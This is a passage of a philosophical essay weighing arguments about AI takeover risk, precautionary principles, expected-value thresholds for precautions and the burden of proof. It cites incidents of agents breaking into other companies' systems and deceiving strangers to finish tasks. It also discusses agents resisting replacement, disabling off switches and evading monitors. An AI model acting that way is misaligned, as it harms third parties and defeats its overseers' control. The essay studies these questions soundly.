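Thorstad thinks, in effect, that the unprecedented international concern about existential risk from AI needs a correspondingly strong argument. He reports wide agreement that this concern has two main supports, the argument from power-seeking and the singularity hypothesis. The singularity hypothesis, roughly the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpass us, has also faced challenges. If both supports fail, it isn't clear what the concern rests on.

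Tarsney's point about the difficulty of alignment may seem to hold whether or not we accept the forecast. If nobody can be sure before deployment that an agent has the right values, we shouldn't be extremely confident that it is safe.

Tarsney starts his argument by supposing that agents tend to seek power by default, which is the claim the sceptic attacks. He is also unsure whether alignment, meaning reliably removing bad default tendencies, will be hard.

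The difficulty of alignment raises estimates of AI takeover much less if AIs have no default tendency to seek power. Even if you aren't sure what a new lodger values, you can be very confident that he isn't planning to overthrow the government, because hardly anybody is. Not knowing someone's values makes you unsure whether he has a particular bad plan only if you have some reason to think that people like him might have it.

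A sceptic who defeats the original arguments would be wrong to assume that they are still the only reason to expect AI systems to seek power. Flaws in those arguments matter less now that there is other evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sought allies, information and access to other people's systems, and this observation doesn't depend on a theorem. Krakovna and Kramar's model gives another reason, since several goals can fit the same good behaviour in training.

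This evidence makes it unreasonable to be extremely confident that capable agents won't overreach to finish a task, but it doesn't replace everything the forecast provided. An agent that has overreached is a reason to take precautions, though it probably isn't planning a takeover. These incidents also lend some support to the warning about lasting power over humanity, because an agent that grabs access for a small task might grab more for a larger one. But they support that warning much less than they support the warning about overreach.

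### When the argument behind a number may be wrong

Very low estimates face a different problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an argument concludes that a disaster has a tiny probability, they point out, that is the probability if the argument is sound. The argument might contain a mistake, so the probability we should use is

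P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | unsound) × P(unsound)

This is the same formula as before, with the soundness of an argument in place of F. If someone calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, the chance that the calculation is wrong will often matter far more than the calculated figure.

Thorstad's total is 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the reasoning behind it is badly wrong, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in that case, that possibility alone contributes 0.01 per cent, which is 500 times his whole estimate. The overall estimate should then be much larger than his, even with 99 per cent confidence in his reasoning.

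High estimates can be wrong for the same reason, but the correction is proportionally smaller. Soares's figures imply at least a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. If there is a 20 per cent chance that his reasoning is unsound, and the chance of catastrophe would then be 5 per cent, the corrected figure is about 63 per cent. His estimate falls by 14 points, which is a much larger absolute change than in Thorstad's but less than a fifth of the original figure.

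The method is easy to abuse because someone has to choose the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound. Anyone could get a frightening figure for almost any far-fetched danger by saying that the case against it might be mistaken and setting that probability at 1 per cent. In Thorstad's case, setting it at one in a million would add only one in a hundred million, so his estimate would hardly change. Anyone who prefers 1 per cent needs evidence for it beyond the possibility that Thorstad is wrong.

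## When does "it cannot be ruled out" justify precaution?

Someone who has given up the forecast may have only a range for the chance of an AI takeover, such as 0 to 7.4 per cent, and no good reason to favour any figure within it. Expensive precautions could be worth the money if the true chance is near the top of that range, but hardly any precautions would be if it is near zero. Governments have faced the same difficulty with pollution in the North Sea and with genetically modified crops, and some have responded by adopting a precautionary principle, based on the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry.

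Part of the precautionary principle's appeal comes from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. People disregarded signs that it caused lung disease because nobody had proved the connection, and by the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

### A harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts: a harm that some activity might cause, a standard of evidence for the connection between the activity and the harm, and a remedy. Under each version, we should apply the remedy if the evidence meets the standard. Derek Turner and Lauren Hartzell build on his analysis in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). (This is a different Turner from the one who proved the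 power-seeking theorems.)

"It cannot be ruled out" is a standard of evidence, so anyone who uses it to justify precaution still has to say what the harm is and what remedy they propose.

| Harm | Standard of evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A coffee agent disables its off switch | Nobody can rule it out | Move the switch to another room |
| An agent breaks into other people's systems to finish a task | Similar agents have done it | Monitor agents and limit their internet access |
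| AI takeover | Nobody can rule it out | Stop building capable agents |

Moving the switch seems sensible, but stopping all work on capable agents needs more argument, even though the standard of evidence is the same. Stopping the work is a far more burdensome remedy, and the harm it is meant to prevent is also far worse. We therefore can't decide whether "nobody can rule it out" is good enough without considering how bad the harm would be and how much we would give up to prevent it.

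Turner and Hartzell also point out that a "precautionary measure" could mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, or repairing the damage. Repair would not help after a takeover, which is permanent by definition.

### Weak and strong versions

Weak versions of the precautionary principle only rule out using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Under the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This reasoning easily extends to the warning about power-seeking. A company could not cite the lack of proof that its agents will seek power as a reason not to monitor them.

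It doesn't oblige the company to monitor them, though. As Turner and Hartzell note, someone who takes no precautions complies with the Rio wording as long as they don't give uncertainty as their reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks weak versions are trivial because everyone already follows them.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that even a weak version of the precautionary principle limits how we may decide. For example, it counts against using a cost-benefit analysis that needs numerical probabilities when nobody has them. And not everyone already follows it, since people have often cited the lack of proof to argue against regulation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, accuses opponents of AI regulation of doing this now. It says the existential threat from AI could, in theory, require precautionary regulation, but it distinguishes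 the claim that precaution requires regulation from the claim that precaution merely justifies it. A weak version of the principle can't support the first claim.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle require precautions, and some also require an activity's proponents to show that it is safe before it goes ahead. The best-known comes from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed that a threat of harm should lead to precautions even when its causes are not fully established, and that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof. Combined with such a principle, the warning about power-seeking becomes an argument for a ban: nobody can rule out power-seeking, so nobody has shown that capable agents are safe, so nobody may deploy them.

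The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that the proponent must prove safety with absolute certainty. The proponent has to prove it only up to some threshold, and the argument for a ban depends on where we set that threshold. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that researchers should scrutinise every claim that an AI system is safe as though it were false, and demand stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible the failure would be. Designers of commercial aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't apply that figure to AI, because AI researchers lack the accident records and stable conditions that would give it a clear meaning. This is a fair point, but it leaves developers unable to tell when they have enough evidence.

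### When every option might end badly

Sunstein's main objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle is that they forbid everything. Suppose a principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. A government that follows it would have to stop a hospital from using an AI agent, since nobody can rule out that the agent will seek power. But nobody can rule out that patients will die without the agent, so the same principle also forbids stopping the hospital.

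The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein is attacking an unusual version of the precautionary principle. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and of holding back are rarely equal. For example, using asbestos killed people, while doing without it was inconvenient. Randall accepts that a precaution shouldn't increase the overall level of threat.

His reply works well for asbestos but less well for AI, because people on both sides say that their opponents' policy could end in catastrophe. Manson saw a similar problem in what he called the catastrophe principle, which combines a catastrophic harm with the lowest possible standard of evidence. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The usual objection is that there might instead be a God who punishes people who believe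 in order to be safe. Similarly, a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. If we halt AI development, we might lack the technology to stop a terrible pandemic, or leave the work to less careful people who ignore the halt. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for more attention to "the astronomical opportunity cost of its absence".

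One answer is that we should compare the evidence for the two catastrophes, not just note that both are possible. Another is that a takeover is permanent, whereas a ten-year halt delays most of the benefits of AI by ten years. The lost benefits are astronomical only if the halt never ends. These answers support monitoring and perhaps a short delay. They are less convincing for a very long halt, because governments might find it hard to lift and people who died before it ended would miss the benefits.

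### What a precaution has to achieve

Expected value gives us a way to compare measures of different sizes. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that a measure costs c and removes a fraction r of the risk. The measure lowers the expected loss by p × r × L, so it pays when this is more than c, or

p > c / (r × L)

If the measure costs 0.1 per cent of L and halves the risk, it is worth taking when p is above 0.2 per cent (0.001 / 0.5). The table compares this measure with two others. All the costs and effects are invented.

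| Measure | Cost as a share of L | Share of the risk removed | Pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring that works fairly well | 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Monitoring that agents can usually evade | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| A long halt | 5% | 50% | 10% |

The forecaster in the earlier invented case started with a takeover estimate of 11 per cent, which would justify all three measures. An undercutting objection lowered her estimate to 5.6 per cent. That is too low to justify the halt, but the expected benefit of good monitoring is still 28 times its cost. At 2.4 per cent, her estimate after the rebuttal, the benefit is still 12 times the cost. Cheap measures can therefore be justified even after the forecast is defeated, provided that they work. Monitoring that agents can usually evade needs as high a takeover probability to justify it as the halt does.

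The sceptics who put existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12 per cent would have to refuse even good monitoring at this price, though they could accept it at half the cost. "Cheap" here also means cheap compared with L. If we valued humanity's future at a hundred years of world output, 0.1 per cent of it would be more than a month's output. Most of the precautions people propose for AI agents cost far less than that.

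The formula can also take account of the chance that a precaution backfires. If the measure has a probability b of causing an equally large loss itself, it pays only when

p > (c / L + b) / r

If good monitoring has a one-in-a-thousand chance of backfiring, p must be at least 0.4 per cent to justify it, instead of 0.2. So a precaution can still be justified even if it might cause a catastrophe, but anyone who objects to it on those grounds has to say how likely that catastrophe is, and why.

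An agent may seek power and fail, so p is lower than the 50 per cent chance of power-seeking by the first superintelligent agent, which Tarsney thought more than enough to worry about. If a power-seeking agent had a 1 per cent chance of taking over, p would be 0.5 per cent, which is high enough to justify good monitoring but far too low to justify the halt. The halt would be justified only if the agent's chance of success were above 20 per cent.

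Expected value doesn't settle what to do with a range from 0 to 7.4 per cent, because the range includes figures on both sides of 0.2 per cent. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a similar problem for the proposal to protect any AI system whose probability of being sentient exceeds some threshold. We can't apply that rule with confidence if we can't tell which side of the threshold a system is on.

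### Tiny chances of vast losses

A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic to torture a trillion people. You are almost certain that he is lying. But if you multiply the harm by the tiny probability that he is telling the truth, the result may still be worse than losing your wallet. If it isn't, he can threaten more people. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks we should always maximise expected value.

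Suppose that a measure to make AI safer costs $100 billion and halves the risk of a catastrophe that we value at a $10 quadrillion loss. The measure is worth its cost if the chance of the catastrophe without it is above one in 50,000. If we then count all the people who might ever live and decide that the loss is a million times greater, the threshold falls to one in 50 billion. No evidence about AI could distinguish a chance that small from zero. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) object that some people assign such a large loss to extinction that preventing it would always have to be everyone's top priority.

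This is a good objection to someone who relies on a bare possibility and makes up for the lack of evidence with a very large L. It doesn't work against someone with evidence for a probability of 5 per cent, or even 1 per cent. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that.

We can also resist the mugger without ignoring small risks altogether. A huge L makes far-fetched disasters that the precaution might cause look as important as those it might prevent, so it doesn't favour caution in particular. And we can refuse to consider a threat until someone shows that it's credible. The philosopher David Resnik suggests that arguments for a threat's plausibility can appeal to considerations such as precedent, analogy and how well the threat fits with what we already know. The mugger can't offer any of these. There is now a precedent for an agent breaking into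 a company's computers to finish a task. An AI takeover has no precedent, though one can argue by analogy from smaller cases.

### Gardiner's conditions

If we have no useful probabilities, we could follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In general this is too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is worth either 7 or 6 and another is worth either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if each option has a 99 per cent chance of the better result, their expected values are 6.99 and 14.9, so it would be absurd to give up 7.91 in expected value just to raise the worst outcome by 1.

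The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would use maximin only under four conditions:

- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

Buying insurance is his everyday example. You give up a little money, which you can manage without, to avoid a loss you couldn't bear.

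AI takeover seems to meet the condition about probabilities. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave estimates from 0.00002 per cent to at least 77 per cent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such figures have no proper basis, that would support using maximin. Most people would also find a permanent loss of human control unacceptable.

The condition about gains is harder to meet. Nobody cares much about the convenience of having an off switch next to the coffee agent, but a long halt would mean giving up possible medical treatments, which a person with an incurable disease may care about very much. The economist Jonathan Aldred, in his reading of this condition, suggests that some losses are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, but a dying person might not agree that a takeover is such a loss.

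Whether a takeover is realistic enough to justify using maximin depends partly on the arguments for the forecast, so undercutting those arguments also weakens the case for maximin. Some philosophers rely more on observed behaviour. *Precautionary reasoning and AI survival strategies* treats results from tests of 16 models as evidence of "ostensible agency", meaning purposeful behaviour that responds to context. The paper argues that this is enough to create precautionary obligations, even without agreement on whether AI systems are conscious. But these tests are better evidence that agents will resist replacement in some situations than that they could realistically take over the world.

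Maximin also gives little support to moderate precautions, because it ignores how likely the worst outcome is. If monitoring makes a takeover much less likely but still possible, the worst outcome is a takeover with or without monitoring, so maximin gives no reason to monitor. It favours a measure only if that measure removes the worst outcome. Moving the off switch might do that for a coffee agent, and a halt that everyone obeyed might do it for AI takeover. Gardiner's rule would therefore support the halt if it supported anything, but his conditions are most in doubt for a halt.

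### Steel's consistency test

Steel's version of the precautionary principle can support partial measures. He holds that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat, and that the harm, the standard of evidence and the remedy must be proportionate to one another. To be proportionate, a version of the principle must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends (consistency), and it must favor the least costly of the precautions it can consistently recommend (efficiency).

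He suggests starting with a safety target, counting any failure to meet it as the harm, and then choosing the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

Suppose we want to avoid an AI takeover, and our standard of evidence for taking precautions is that nobody can rule the danger out. This standard supports a halt to AI development. But nobody can rule out that a halt would cause a takeover by pushing development into secret laboratories with worse safety, so the same standard also supports not halting. By Steel's test, it is therefore too weak to justify a halt.

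We could require more than "it cannot be ruled out" by asking for a credible way the harm could happen and some observed behaviour of the relevant kind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face give us a reason to monitor agents and isolate them during tests. I know of no comparable evidence that monitoring would cause a takeover, so this stricter standard doesn't lead to contradictory advice.

A halt might pass this test too, depending on how good the evidence is that it would drive development into secrecy. The efficiency requirement still favors monitoring if monitoring is enough to meet the target. If it isn't, a halt could be the least burdensome measure that meets it. People who accept Steel's principle can therefore disagree about a halt because they disagree about how well the milder measures work.

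The standard of evidence can also be too high. Turner and Hartzell warn that if we demand too much evidence before we recognise a threat, the precautionary principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. An extreme example would be waiting for an agent to attempt a takeover before taking precautions.

### One release at a time

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that the principle would require, or even permit, a ban on risky AI, because the answer depends on how many decisions we consider together. Releasing one slightly better system adds very little risk and may do a lot of good, so a principle that applies only above some level of risk would probably allow it. Applied to the whole series of releases, the same principle would probably recommend caution. The principle doesn't determine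 whether we should consider releases individually or together, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to prefer the short-term view, as they have with climate change.

Suppose that each of 200 releases carries an independent 0.05 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each is well below a threshold of 0.2 per cent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9995^200 ≈ 9.5 per cent

Expected value is less sensitive to this choice. If a safety measure halves the risk of a release, it is worth up to 0.025 per cent of L when we consider that release alone, and about 0.023 per cent of L per release when we consider all 200 together. The trouble comes mainly from treating every risk below a threshold as zero. A regulator who has to use a threshold could apply it to the total risk from a company's planned releases over several years.

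### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of existential catastrophe. In their 2024 essay, they say a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as car insurers do, or from a reliable model, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. Neither is available for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimated chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

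Good track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same except that she says 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of them was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers throughout her career without anyone being able to tell from her score.

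Their other objection is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They still favor government policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, favours resilience over nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download. The paper argues that this would be very hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread, and that it would make society depend on a few companies whose failures could affect everyone. Resilience includes making harm less likely when something goes wrong and limiting the damage. Many of the measures the paper recommends, such as early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting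 and whistleblower protection, would be useful whatever AI turns out to be like.

Someone who accepts only the warning can support all of these. The disagreement is about restrictions, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against them has several answers.

A reader who commented on the 2024 essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. The reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

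Unreliable estimates also matter less when they all lead to the same decision. Both medians from the tournament are above the 0.2 per cent needed to justify good monitoring in the invented example, but below the 10 per cent needed to justify the halt. Unreliability is a bigger problem for someone who wants the halt, because a quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, which would justify it, and nobody can show that they are better forecasters than the rest.

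The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes a different premise, that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. If it spreads quickly, society will have less time to become resilient. Resilience is also of limited use after a takeover, because people would no longer be able to recover. It therefore has to protect against takeover by detecting dangerous agents and stopping them early.

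Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary commercial caution to provide much of this precaution. They imagine a robot that is told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and tries to steal them. They say its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. That may be true of a robot in a shop, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested when they reached another company's systems, and nobody had decided to trust them with access.

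*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI has dangers its own developers can't foresee and that these justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. The paper accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but says that restrictions need a stronger justification if they respond to harm that hasn't happened yet, burden people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal process of government.

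These criteria count more heavily against some restrictions than others. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss misuse, where a terrorist or hacker does the harm and the company only made the tool. When a company's own agent breaks into someone else's computers, the company is much more directly responsible, and the harm has already happened. A law requiring companies to isolate and monitor agents during tests would therefore be easier to justify by their criteria than a ban on releasing models to the public.

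Governments can't entirely avoid judging how large the risk is, even if they refuse to put a number on it. If a halt really would cost 5 per cent of L and halve the risk, a government that rejects it as too costly is acting as though p is below 10 per cent. The government could instead reject the halt because it restricts people's freedom, but most people would accept some loss of freedom to prevent a catastrophe that was likely enough.

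## Who bears the burden of proof?

When neither side can establish how likely an AI takeover is, each tends to say that the burden of proof is on the other. Some think people who predict catastrophe should prove it, while others think companies should prove their systems are safe before exposing anyone else to them.

A burden of proof is a duty to supply an argument or evidence, together with a rule about what happens if that duty isn't met. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt, and the defendant goes free if it fails. People arguing about AI often leave out this rule, so they can agree on who has the burden and still disagree about what should happen if that person doesn't meet it.

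### Three burdens

Suppose a company is considering putting the coffee agent in a shared kitchen. Anna says the agent will disable its off switch, and Ben says it won't. The manager installs it without commenting on either claim.

| Who has the burden | Why | What follows if they don't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever asserts a claim | They want other people to believe it | Nobody else has to believe the claim, though it may still be true |
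| Whoever departs from a starting presumption | The presumption is where reasonable people begin | The presumption stands |
| Whoever imposes a risk on others | The others would suffer the harm | They may not go ahead, or must add safeguards |

Anna and Ben have both made claims, so both should give some evidence. If neither has any, the rest of the office has no reason to believe either of them. Ben's claim isn't true just because Anna has failed to prove hers.

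Ben might say that he wins anyway, because kitchen appliances hardly ever resist being switched off. He is now relying on a presumption that is reasonable for kettles, but Anna can reply that the agent isn't much like a kettle. They then disagree about which presumption to start from, and neither can settle that by repeating that the other has the burden of proof.

The manager has exposed everyone who uses the kitchen to a risk they didn't choose, so they can reasonably ask him to show that the risk is small, even though he has asserted nothing. If he can't, they can ask him to move the switch or take the agent away without knowing whether Anna is right.

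### A picture of a distant planet

An exchange in the comments on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much a presumption can matter. Its author had complained that the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence are about which minds and goals are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. A commenter replied that these ideas had refuted two views popular at the time. One was that a smart enough AI would work out what is right and do it. The other was that an AI wouldn't hurt us unless it hated us or somebody had programmed it to. The author thought people had then jumped too quickly from "other people are wrong" to "arguments for AI risk are right".

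The commenter asked the author to think about the Earth-sized planet farthest from us in the Milky Way. We know almost nothing about its surface, but we can be very confident that it doesn't match a particular picture of a planet's surface, even if our own planet does. The picture shows only a tiny fraction of the possible surfaces, and it makes little difference that nature doesn't pick planets at random. The commenter thought the same was true of AI and concluded that the burden of proof falls on "whoever wants to claim that AI will be fine by default".

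The author called this argument circular. We know that unbounded, large-scale goals lead to convergent instrumental goals, but we don't understand the range of possible goals well enough to say that all but a very small part of it leads to disaster. Anyone who says so is already assuming that goals are unbounded by default. The author accepted that arguments from coherence theorems, which connect rational choice with maximising utility, could in principle remove the circularity. But critics had attacked those arguments, and the author had seen no replies.

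The planet comparison works because the picture is so exact, but an AI could be safe in many ways. The coffee agent might be harmless because it wants only one cup of coffee, because it hates fighting, or because it wants to do what its owner would approve of. It would be fairer to compare the claim that AI will be safe to a broad claim about the planet, such as that it has mountains. The number of possible maps gives us no reason to doubt that claim.

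The commenter argued that safe goals are rare, because every goal people had imagined for a superintelligence seemed very likely to lead to catastrophe once they spelled it out. They had tried hard to find exceptions, but even "Place this strawberry on that plate, then do nothing else" didn't work. The author replied that a human can have that goal without causing a catastrophe. Nobody knows how to turn the strawberry goal into a simple formula that a superintelligence could safely maximise, but nobody knows how to put a simple formula into such a machine either, so the author saw no reason to expect its goal to be one.

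The commenter answered with a story in which you wake up in the body of a giant robot on an alien planet. The aliens, who are much slower and stupider than you, order you to put a berry on a plate. You could easily kill them, take over their computer and rescue your friends on Earth. The commenter thinks you wouldn't bother with the berry. Perhaps people seem to have modest goals only because they are weak, or because they share the values of those around them.

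The berry story is a good warning against judging an agent by how it behaves while it is weak. But you would ignore the berry because you already care about your friends, and the story doesn't show that a trained agent would have a similar competing desire.

### What a loaded die can tell us

The commenter also compared AI to a loaded die with unfamiliar symbols. At first you think that one symbol is bad, but then you learn that all but one are bad. You should now expect a bad result, even though you know the symbols aren't equally likely. If there are 20 symbols and you have no idea which of them the loading favours, the chance of a good result has fallen from 95 to 5 per cent.

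But developers are trying to load the die in favour of the good symbol. Suppose they succeed with probability q, and that if they fail, all 20 symbols are equally likely. The chance of a good result is then

q + (1 − q) / 20

This is 14.5 per cent if q is 10 per cent, and 90.5 per cent if q is 90 per cent. The number of bad symbols matters much less than how well developers can load the die, and we can't work that out by counting symbols.

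The author took a similar view, citing our past experience that "we build things that do what we want". The commenter called this "reference class tennis". We could just as well compare AI to an invasive species that displaces existing ones, or to the many technologies that did what their makers wanted but had bad side effects. People who are optimistic about AI can also argue this way. *Success without dignity*, a post about how we might avoid an AI takeover, says that "Luck could be enough" should be the strong default, which puts the burden of proof on the other side.

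A presumption of this sort works like a prior probability, which is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the evidence in question. Bayes' theorem says how evidence should change it:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the agent is safe / chance if it is unsafe)

Suppose that before a test, one person gives a new agent a 1 per cent chance of being safe and another gives it 90 per cent.

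| How much likelier the result is from a safe agent | Person who began at 1% | Person who began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.9% | 96.4% |
| 100 times | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 times | 99.0% | 99.999% |

Strong enough evidence will bring two people with different starting views close together, leaving them little reason to argue about the burden of proof. If the evidence is weak, they will still disagree about almost everything. Each may then say that the other has the burden, but this only restates their starting positions.

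The commenter seemed to accept something like this, and was glad that people were moving from arguments about the burden of proof to a more rigorous understanding. If geologists learnt how continents drift, for example, they could say which maps of the distant planet were likely. The two also agreed more than the planet comparison suggests. The author thought people were right to become more worried when they heard the classic arguments, and the commenter thought there was a 50 per cent chance that people had become too worried.

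### Thorstad's demand

Thorstad puts the burden on those who warn about AI power-seeking. He says Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a strong claim and needs "a correspondingly strong argument". This is fair, since anyone who claims that many agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity should be able to explain why.

Thorstad holds the international concern about AI risk, which he calls unprecedented, to the same standard. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened an international summit on existential risks from AI. Thorstad says that in 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, received over $600 million for work on such risks, and that California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill largely about them.

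But a weaker argument can justify a cheap policy. A summit, for example, could be worth holding even if Thorstad is right that nobody has established Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Many people who want a policy response don't rely on the forecast. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* says that most experts who warn of an existential threat from AI claim only that the risk is unclear and so cannot be discounted, not that it is highly probable. The paper quotes a description of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, as covering AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Thorstad could reasonably ask what evidence anyone has about such models.

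Thorstad's demand has more force when money and attention could go elsewhere. He points out that doubts about speculative threats make work on poverty, global health or climate change more attractive. Money spent on AI safety can't also buy malaria nets, and the people who would have used those nets deserve a better reason than that nobody can rule out an AI takeover.

### Supporting a number or supporting safety

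A forecaster has to justify the probability they give. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, says for example that human extinction is "the default outcome" if governments don't halt AI development. A critical post, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, accepts that AI takeover is plausible but says that Yudkowsky's argument for a probability above 98 per cent doesn't stand up. A much lower probability would still be terrifying, but the objection is fair because anyone who gives a figure that high has to explain why almost every way of avoiding takeover would fail.

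Herd agrees in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that an organisation that supports a policy because of its estimate of the probability of doom should provide evidence for that estimate. But he warns against assuming that a low estimate makes government intervention bad. If the organisation can't support its estimate, it loses its own reason for the policy, but there may be other reasons to support it.

Someone who warns that an AI agent might seek power doesn't need to show that it is likely to. She claims that nobody has good enough evidence that the agent is safe, and she asks the developer for some. She can support this claim by explaining what the developer's evidence leaves open, which is usually much easier than predicting what the agent will do. But she should also identify a credible danger and say how much confidence in the agent's safety would satisfy her, especially if, like Russell in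 Bengio's account, she thinks 99.9 per cent is too low. If no evidence could satisfy her, she is in effect asking for a ban.

Some people accept the burden of arguing that AI is safe. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues from experience that AI systems are "really nice and somewhat naive". It says they have become better at following developers' intentions as reinforcement learning has increased, and are very hard to make dishonest or evil just by prompting.

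This is the right kind of evidence because it is about systems people have built. But it is hard to reconcile with the incidents of July 2026, in which agents deceived strangers and attacked a company to help with their tasks. We can also infer little from it about how an agent would behave if it had a good chance of gaining lasting power.

### Changing the subject when challenged

When somebody refutes a forecaster's argument, she may reply, "Then prove to me that it's safe." Is she cheating?

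If a developer is exposing other people to a serious risk, it owes them evidence of safety whether or not anyone has forecast that AI will seek power. A bad argument for that forecast doesn't cancel the duty. But the person who made the argument has to give up any measure that only the forecast could justify, just as a doctor with a bad reason for saying a patient probably has cancer has to give up recommending chemotherapy.

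She also can't use the developer's lack of proof to bring the forecast back. An inspector might close a restaurant that has no records of its fridge temperatures, because customers shouldn't have to take the risk. But he can't then claim that the fish is poisonous, because the missing records are at most weak evidence of that.

A developer can change the subject too. When asked for evidence that its agent is safe, it may instead criticise the evidence that the agent is dangerous, and then release the agent.

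It helps when people say openly which claim they are defending. In the exchange about the planet, the author asked whether the commenter still thought that the vast majority of possible goals lead to disaster, or only that people had been justified in thinking so at the time. The commenter admitted that they had started with the claim about the past and were unsure about the present. The commenter had changed position, but not deceptively, because the author could see what had changed.

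The author also had to correct a mistake, having insisted that Bostrom wrote only of "a wide range" of goals. Bostrom had written "almost all" in the paragraph before his definition. This makes it harder to say that forecasters invented the stronger claim later, but it gives them no more evidence for it.

### Reversing the burden in law

Courts usually expect whoever brings a complaint to prove it. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to re-examine a case about French nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The Court refused, but Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented. He argued that a country that fears irreversible environmental damage may be unable to prove its case, because the country that threatens the damage has most of the information. He saw the precautionary principle as a legal response to this difficulty. In his view, the Court could consider provisional protection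 before it had full scientific evidence, and France could later supply that evidence to refute New Zealand's fears.

His argument fits AI companies quite well. They have the models, the training records and the logs of what their agents did, while outsiders see only what the companies show them. Even METR had only six days at OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. It would be unfair to demand that outsiders prove the danger when they can't inspect the evidence.

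France could at least study the rock under its nuclear test site, but nobody, including the developer, has a record of what an AI agent would do if it could take over the world. Reversing the burden of proof can make a company reveal what it knows, but it can't create missing evidence. If nobody has the evidence, whoever has the burden loses. We then have to decide whether it would be worse to hold back a safe system or to release a dangerous one, which depends on how long we would hold back the safe system and how bad the danger is.

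*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that the right to life therefore obliges states to regulate AI to reduce a possible risk of extinction. The paper accepts that the principle's exact legal content is still in dispute. The duty would fall on governments, which could meet it by making companies prove that their systems are safe, but could instead choose inspections or limits on what agents can access.

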